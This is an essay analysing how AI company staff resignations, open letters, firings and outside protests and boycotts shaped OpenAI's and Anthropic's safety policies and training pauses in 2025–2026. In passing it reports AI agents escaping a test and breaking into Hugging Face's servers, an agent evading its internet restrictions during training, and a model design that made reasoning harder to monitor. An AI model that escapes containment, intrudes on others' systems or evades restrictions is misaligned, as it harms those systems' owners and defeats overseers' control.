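In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department to analyse drone footage with AI, under Project Maven. After staff found out, about 4,000 signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Staff pressure is the obvious explanation, since the Pentagon wanted to continue and the public had known little about the project before employees objected. But the contract was small for Google, and other contractors carried on the work, much as another company could supply napalm after Dow lost its bid.

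Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Its AI leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. Some employees complained, but they did not protest on the scale of 2018. Since then, Google had laid off thousands of people and fired about 50 over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, so objecting had become riskier. Rivals were also selling AI to the military by then. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and Google could withdraw it once its staff were no longer able or willing to protest as they had in 2018.

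The most powerful employee action at any AI company helped a chief executive against his own board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including two with ties to effective altruism. Microsoft and other investors had also pressed for his return, and many employees hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the employees' threat might have been enough by itself, because a board can't run a company without staff.

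The job of OpenAI's board was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, but staff got its decision to fire Sam Altman reversed by threatening to leave. The board had not accused Altman of neglecting safety. The threat of exit that Hirschman described works just as well for staff who want the company to grow faster.

Employees who wanted more caution had much less effect when they left. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, and Leike publicly complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team and kept releasing models. But the departures that spring did lead OpenAI to stop threatening to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to promise silence, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and OpenAI dropped the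 threat within days of a journalist publishing the terms. The change probably didn't delay any model, but it made it easier for people who left later to explain why they had left.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise to delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to an Axios report quoted in armageddonprose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*. Anthropic argued that if one company holds back alone, less careful rivals take over. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is closest and it will be most tempted to cut corners.

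Advocates of inside engagement expect worried staff to make such policies stricter, but Karnofsky, a longtime funder of work on AI risk, led the rewrite. He may have been right that Anthropic would never have kept the old pledge, and if so, the company lost little by admitting it. Outsiders can't tell whether working at Anthropic taught him what was practical or, as Elmore would expect, made him more willing to excuse his employer.

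Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned the same month. He wrote in a public letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, found the letter badly lacking in specifics. In it, Sharma asked for no particular change, and Anthropic is not known to have made any in response.

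### The July letter and the August pauses

In July 2026 employees of several frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By September 1,386 of them had signed it, according to Financial Express (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down, because competition put each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

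Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A letter puts little pressure on a chief executive who has signed it, though his staff can remind him of it later.

That same month, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies were responding partly to growing alarm among staff, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

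The incidents explain more of the restraint than the letter does, because the companies stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, and the letter had asked for something else. Staff may still have made it harder for the companies to carry on as before, since they knew what had happened and many were already worried. The restraint did not last long at OpenAI. Nolan reports that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable released model.

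In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which frequently ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an updated version of a cheaper model. Any company might hesitate to sell a model that frequently ignored instructions, whatever its staff thought.

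### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. His post had nearly 150 million views when Olson discussed it in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*

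Researchers had resigned with warnings before, but this time current employees agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Both spoke while Anthropic was preparing to go public. This is hard to reconcile with Elmore's view that working inside the companies inevitably corrupts people, though she could answer that both kept working there.

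The post contained nothing new to Coxon's colleagues. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen AI workers. But the post made them bolder, and some urged senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She told people to consider whether they should leave and, if they stayed, how they could use their leverage.

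Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also promised to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call for a slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it.

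Coxon probably had more influence on when Amodei spoke, and how strongly, than on what he believed. Amodei had already signed the July letter, models had been breaking into other companies' systems all summer, and the essay, a 3,800-word argument about the future of the industry, may have taken him longer than four days to write.

Coxon also had an effect in Washington. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called the outpouring a wake-up call and wanted a new agency to regulate AI, while senators including Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. Curi reports that executives were adapting to political backlash as well as to their staff. The two pressures partly overlap, because politicians were reacting to what employees had said. But the public had also grown more sceptical about AI and data centres, so the staff weren't responsible for all of the political pressure.

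Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks internal and public criticism has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He believes that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear losing staff who decide they are working for the villains. Coxon did leave, but his departure alarmed Anthropic much more than the loss of one researcher would have, because his colleagues agreed with him.

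### OpenAI's change of policy

Staff at OpenAI say they helped shift the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. Curi cites a transparency bill in Illinois and a bill on independent audits in California, which OpenAI backed only at the last moment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some researchers openly criticised the group.

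An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged plenty of internal debate, but said the speed at which its own technology was advancing drove its policy. A company has little reason to admit that its staff can overrule it, while employees have some reason to exaggerate their influence. Someone close to the Trump administration, frustrated by OpenAI's changes of position, told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company. That source wasn't trying to flatter the staff, but may have been looking for someone to blame.

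Reports of employees shaping company policy come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta provides a comparison. It withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own election spending on AI, according to a journalist quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The comparison is rough, because some of Meta's staff had signed the July letter, but it suggests that money was leaving these campaigns partly because fighting regulation had become unpopular or ineffective.

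The change at OpenAI was also incomplete. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were still on opposite sides of a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Curi's sources say the companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make it as favourable as possible. An employee who persuades her company to support a bill may therefore win its support only for the mildest version.

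### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment and had recently written publicly about the dangers of AI. Korbak had posted on 11 September, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. Its research leaders later described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, but would not say what it was. In a statement printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the leaders said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

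The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow what a system is doing and why. The researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

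The Wall Street Journal later reported a more specific cause for the dispute. In September, an article had described a design in Astra that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for humans to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules.

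Wiblin thought OpenAI's stated reasons looked like pretexts, because it had dismissed all three researchers at the same hour but told each of them something different. The leak inquiry might explain why it dismissed them together. OpenAI's account also has some support because it did not fire other critics, such as Julie Steele, a safety researcher who had said publicly that AI companies needed to slow down. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared.

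Both accounts could be largely true. If a design makes a model harder to monitor, a safety researcher may feel obliged to warn people outside the company, while the company will regard the same details as a trade secret. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

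Whatever the motive, colleagues are likely to be more careful about what they tell outsiders. OpenAI seems willing to tolerate an employee who says that AI may kill everyone, a claim that requires no confidential information. But an outside expert or a legislator usually needs more detail to act. OpenAI also said it was completing contracts to place outside assessors within the company. They could reduce the need for leaks if they had enough access and were free to publish what they found.

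### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has long argued that leading the industry gives it the influence in Washington to press for adequate laws. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been quietly showing to members of Congress.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal court, and no other federal agency could stop a model on its own. Wiblin adds that each order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its case again. The bill would also override state laws on publishing safety information, independent evaluation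 and incident reports.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. He argued that Anthropic's bill might even make it harder to stop a dangerous model than passing no new law would. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

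Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was kinder at first. In a reaction thezvi quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the bill pretty reasonable and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing one at all. He also saw a possible reason to limit the government's emergency powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. This was a realistic worry for Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration earlier that year. Wiblin accepted the worry but thought Anthropic could have addressed it by leaving the power to stop models with the states, or by letting state attorneys general go to the same court.

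Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language. He pointed out that it would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, not just from releasing it. thezvi called that a big improvement but still judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. He also noted that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the bill's thresholds.

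Within four days Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin was not satisfied, because the changes it described would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate companies' ability to shut a model down, but not halt a model themselves. Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November, writing that any federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to exceed it in most areas. He also proposed blocking the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

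Nearly all the known critics were outside Anthropic. thezvi wrote quickly so that employees could ask questions about the draft, and Wiblin urged them to tell the company it was a bad proposal. Some may have done so, but there is no public account of it. Congress was also about to change hands, which made a weak compromise less useful to everyone. The episode is better evidence that public criticism can influence Anthropic than that its employees can. The members of its policy team are employees too, and they had been circulating the draft in the same month that Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

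Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including the draft bill and the loss of the pause pledge. Amodei replied at length, citing costly decisions such as delaying Anthropic's Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both lists appear to be accurate, so counting good and bad decisions can't settle whether insiders have made Anthropic safer.

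### How much delay the pauses caused

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, giving the company time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he said no incident had prompted the delay. His statement makes the delay the best candidate for a pause that worried insiders brought about, although the summer's incidents, a federal investigation and the coming change in Congress had given Anthropic other reasons to look careful.

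| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Security incidents |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Security incidents |
| OpenAI, from late September | Training of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | An agent's evasion of internet restrictions |
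| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Nobody has published a measurement of how much these pauses delayed AI. Adding up the weeks would exaggerate the delay, since a company that stops one kind of training can continue other research and may work faster afterwards. A few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate held for a year, Anthropic would make about 92 weeks of progress at its earlier pace, even if the six-week delay stopped all progress while it lasted.

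A delay at one company can also set back the world's best model by less time than it sets back the company. Suppose Anthropic would have finished the world's best model in week 10 and a rival would have matched it in week 12. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the world still gets a model that good in week 12, only two weeks later than it would have. If the rival was already ahead, the world's best model isn't delayed. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but those small gaps also limit how long one company can delay the best available model.

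Even a short delay could do a lot of good if, as in the earlier break-even example, each month of delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A six-week delay across the whole industry would then lower it by about 0.14 points, roughly 140 times what the safety researcher in that example achieved through her research. If the 1,386 people who signed the July letter had together caused that delay, each would have contributed about 0.0001 points by signing, a tenth of what the researcher achieved. Their contribution would be far smaller if the delay was only two weeks or would have happened without them.

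Amodei also announced a limit on how soon Anthropic uses new models to build their successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make them 10% faster, the wait delays progress by little more than a day. If it would double their speed, the delay is a week, so the rule would matter more as AI took over more of the research. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow the company for longer than either measure, depending on how many moved and who replaced them.

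Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind. Although one day's trading can have many causes, fear of hurting shareholders would be a poor reason not to do it again.

Amodei still rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A longer slowdown therefore depends on the companies acting together. They have feared that an agreement among themselves could break competition law. According to one former employee, Anthropic has also made cooperation harder.

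Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, published a letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which relays a Business Insider report, he had left partly because he was no longer sure that the company made the world better. He praised its research and the sacrifices it had made for safety, but thought it pushed the frontier largely because it trusted nobody else to lead, which gives its staff a reason to think the worst of OpenAI. He admitted that he had been too prejudiced against Altman. He had once called Anthropic's culture a hive mind. He wanted Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more, and Anthropic's staff to meet people from the rest of the industry.

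Zarkesh's letter came a day after Anthropic announced its delay, so it can't have caused the delay. But it suggests a drawback of gathering worried people in one company, which Carlsmith had also feared when he joined. Anthropic's staff may be well placed to persuade Amodei to wait six weeks, but if they have come to distrust everyone at OpenAI, they will find it harder to arrange for OpenAI to wait too.

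## Public campaigns against AI companies and their side effects

People outside AI companies cannot withhold their labour, but they can embarrass a company, stop buying its products or alarm politicians. Several protest groups have tried such tactics. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds lawful demonstrations and wants a treaty to halt the training of more powerful models. Stop AI uses non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking doors, and wants a permanent ban on AGI. Stop the AI Race, led by the former safety researcher Michaël Trazzi, asks the chief executive of every AI company to promise to pause if the others do.

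### Marches and hunger strikes

KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that in February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had refused to leave OpenAI's property. The protesters wanted the company shut down. PauseAI made a much smaller demand that June, when about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind in London to complain that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing the safety information it had promised. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint, which they could do without believing that AI will kill everyone.

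On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He asked Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and do everything he could to end the race. Trazzi began his own strike outside DeepMind a few days later, asking Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if its rivals also stopped. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) quotes Trazzi as saying that if enough leaders said this publicly, a coordinated pause would follow. He ended his strike within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat (The San Francisco Standard, *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI*, 2025). Another protester, Denys Sheremet, carried on in London.

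Neither company stopped, but Trazzi's condition answers their usual excuse, that a developer who pauses alone hands the lead to someone worse. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he replied, "I think so." *Stop AI Race* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Stop the AI Race mentions this reply on its website. It is hard to credit the hunger strike with a three-word answer given four months later. The answer also committed Hassabis to little, since he could continue if any one rival refused to pause.

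Trazzi counted nearly 200 people at a march past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, which he called the biggest AI safety protest in American history. On 11 July a larger crowd marched to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Financial Express estimated about 400 people, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites a lower figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. The marchers wanted to keep existing AI systems and stop only the training of more capable ones.

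The crowds in San Francisco did not grow that autumn, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation had made news around the world. Dozens marched on 17 September. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen gathered outside OpenAI on 20 October, in a walkout that a new group called Irreplaceable had organised in 50 cities and on college campuses. For the protest at Anthropic on the day of its listing, UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* gives a count of about three dozen by 11 in the morning, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* gives more than 100. The July march was on a Saturday and the later events were on working days, which may explain some of the difference in turnout, but even a few hundred people is a small crowd for a cause whose supporters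 say it concerns everyone's survival.

The September march came closest to the strategy of stigmatising AI work. Its participants called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for international limits, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). No resignations are publicly known to have resulted. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that warns about AI risk, doubted that the November protest would have much effect on Anthropic's staff, and told reporters that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

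### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the largest consumer campaign, had little to do with catastrophic risk. A few dozen left-leaning Americans in their teens and twenties started it in late January 2026 to ask people to stop using ChatGPT. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump, and that the American immigration authority screened job applicants with a tool built on OpenAI's technology. About 17,000 people signed up on the campaign's website in the first weeks, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*.

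The boycott of OpenAI grew once people could compare the company with a rival. At the end of February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees that they would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

*ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) reports how app removals and downloads changed after the deal. On Saturday 28 February, nearly four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app as on the day before. New downloads fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday, to about 17% below Friday's level. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Because these are changes in daily rates over one weekend,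 we can't calculate how many users OpenAI lost without knowing how many people normally remove the app.

Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to clarify the terms to rule out domestic surveillance and use by intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. OpenAI seems to have made this concession within days because of public anger, but it kept the contract.

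QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants in early March, including people who had only pledged to quit or posted about the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). By mid-March it claimed over four million, according to Keller's *QuitGPT* (2026). Even if all four million had left, they would have been about 0.4% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. By June ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users, faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Its market share fell below 50% for the first time that month, but Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) links this to the growth of Google's Gemini.

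People who wanted slower AI gained little from the boycott, because many of the customers who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, another frontier company. The boycott did show companies that refusing a lucrative contract can attract customers. That helps campaigners who want to reward restraint, but it doesn't help, and may hurt, those who think Anthropic is as bad as OpenAI.

### What the public thinks

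Americans are more worried about AI than the size of the marches suggests. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in March 2026, 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse. In the same poll, 46% had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones.

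The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults a more specific question in autumn 2025. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to go ahead as fast as possible with little regulation. People often choose the cautious answer when it requires nothing of them, and ChatGPT reached a billion users even though the public says it is worried.

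These questions were about AI, not the people who build it. Someone can think a technology is dangerous and still be proud of a daughter who works on it, as many people are of daughters in the army. Miller needs people to judge the work shameful as well, and the polls do not measure how many do. The evidence about students and junior researchers is anecdotal. Aleesa Carbo, who marched in July, is a Johns Hopkins student and a fellow of MATS, a training programme whose graduates often go on to companies such as Anthropic. She told the Chronicle that people who become more aware of the issue may contact their representatives. Her reported remarks did not condemn the companies' staff.

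### Whether outrage helps insiders

Wiblin thinks criticism from outside and objections from inside work together. In his account, a scandal makes some employees wonder whether they are working for "the bad guys", and the company makes concessions because it expects to lose some of them and have more trouble hiring if it doesn't. He wants journalists to uncover what companies do, experts to explain exactly what is wrong with it, and staff to object and sometimes resign. He argues that events are moving too fast to wait for legislation every time.

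His example is Anthropic's draft federal bill. Anthropic had promoted it privately, so neither its critics nor most of its staff could object until someone leaked it. After the uproar, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better, though he blamed the communication more than the content. But the known critics were mostly outsiders, and Anthropic may have been worried about its reputation in Congress rather than about its staff.

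Some independent evidence suggests that reputation affects recruitment. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But Anthropic was growing very fast, and many engineers probably went for the work or the shares.

If Wiblin is right, it matters a great deal what the outrage is about. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers normally loses 100 a year and is deciding whether to withdraw a bad bill. These invented figures show how many researchers it loses in each case:

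| What outsiders do | Losses if it withdraws the bill | Losses if it keeps the bill | Losses it avoids by giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Criticise the bill | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Condemn all work at the company | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Do both, after the most worried staff have left | 150 | 155 | 5 |

If replacing a researcher costs $5 million, criticism of the bill makes withdrawing it worth $100 million to the company. Blanket condemnation drives away more of the company's people but gives it no reason to withdraw anything, because its reputation will be equally bad whatever it does. The last row adds the selection effect, where general shame has already driven out the people who would have resigned over the bill. Someone who expects stigma to shrink the whole industry may accept this trade, but anyone who wants better conduct from companies that will exist anyway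 should criticise particular acts and be ready to stop when the company corrects them.

Critics of shaming argue that employees who expect outsiders to call them evil will avoid those outsiders, or dismiss even their good arguments as hostility, and so will hear mostly from colleagues. They also argue that shaming makes it harder for people on the two sides to talk to each other, and that the people who do so are the most useful.

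The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had pressed the company to do better, but also defended it when they thought outside criticism was unfair, according to an observer quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), though OpenAI said it was still committed to outside evaluation.

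Nobody attributes those dismissals to shaming. They show that a company can break the connection between insiders and critics by itself. But a company can justify this more easily when the outsiders call its staff murderers than when they are evaluators who found a fault in its model.

Psychologists have studied whether shame makes people defensive, though not at AI companies. They usually distinguish guilt, which concerns a particular act, from shame, which concerns the whole person. June Tangney and colleagues followed inmates released from an American jail and reported in 2014 that those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Proneness to shame had two opposing effects. It led some inmates to blame others for what they had done, and those inmates reoffended more, but it seemed to restrain inmates who did not shift the blame. An engineer at an AI company can easily shift blame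 by saying that a rival would build the same model. The study measured personality, not the effect of being shamed, so it only loosely supports the idea that shaming people makes them defensive.

Coxon himself is a small example of shame working. On 9 November he told an audience at Stanford that his shares in OpenAI were "blood money", but that he liked money. People ridiculed him on social media, and a few days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He had already left the industry and thought the money was tainted, so his critics were holding him to a judgement he shared. Ridicule gives an engineer who thinks she is reducing the risk no new reason to share that judgement.

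### Radical flanks

Radical protest might make people more willing to listen to moderates, even if the protest itself repels them. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's most radical wing on its moderate wing the radical flank effect. It can be positive, if radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if they make the whole movement look irrational. In the 1980s, Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had risen as black radicalism became more prominent in the 1960s, though other changes in that decade may have contributed to the rise.

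Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Their two online experiments, published in 2022, had 2,772 participants in all. One concerned animal rights and the other climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group. The researchers varied whether the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had a radical agenda. Radical tactics made the moderate group seem less radical, so participants identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda had no such effect.

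In a study published in 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. Just Stop Oil, a British group, had disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022 by climbing onto the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people for the researchers before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other news that week could explain some of the change.

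The closest parallels in AI are that Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look moderate, or that PauseAI could make a bill for independent audits look moderate. It is a bigger extrapolation to claim that shaming engineers helps the safety researchers who work beside them. The public does not see a safety researcher at Anthropic as a moderate member of the protest movement, because she works for a company it targets. Both studies also measured support among the general public, but she needs the support of her managers.

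The finding about agendas raises another problem for Miller. The experiments found an effect only from radical tactics, whereas calling AI developers evil and demanding a worldwide ban is radical in content. They didn't test moral insults, which fall between the two. Radical tactics also usually harm the group that uses them. In earlier experiments, published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that staged them, even among people who agreed with its aims.

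### Threats and violence

A movement that says engineers are endangering everyone's children may eventually reach someone who decides to attack an engineer. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a threat from a former member of Stop AI. Stop AI said it had broken with him and remained committed to non-violence. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then made threats at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said he had carried writings about the danger of AI to humanity, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

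If the prosecutors are right, fear of AI was part of the April attacker's motive, but that doesn't show that moral condemnation of AI workers was. People have learned to fear AI from many sources, including the chief executives of the companies that build it. Two incidents are also too few to show whether stigma makes violence more common.

Those who favour stigma can reply that shunning someone is an alternative to violence, and that frightened people are safer in a disciplined movement than alone. The tobacco and landmine campaigns condemned companies fiercely without their supporters attacking executives. This is a fair reply to the claim that stigma must lead to violence, but it is less reassuring about a campaign that compares engineers to mass murderers, since most people think violence against mass murderers is justified. Campaigners can lower the risk by criticising decisions and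 companies instead of naming individual staff. They also have a strategic reason to do this, since a violent attack would give every company a pretext to shut critics out.

### Partisanship

In 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The campaigns against AI companies are more partisan. QuitGPT began over donations to Trump, and one subscriber who cancelled told OpenAI not to "support the fascist regime". Outside the Nasdaq exchange on the day Anthropic went public, about 30 protesters carried flags calling for a freeze on AI, an end to the immigration authority and an end to war. *Stop the Tech Oligarchs*, published by Common Dreams, reports that one protester arrested there also demanded that the government refuse to bail out technology companies. Miller's attack on liberals at a conservative conference was also too partisan,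 but from the right.

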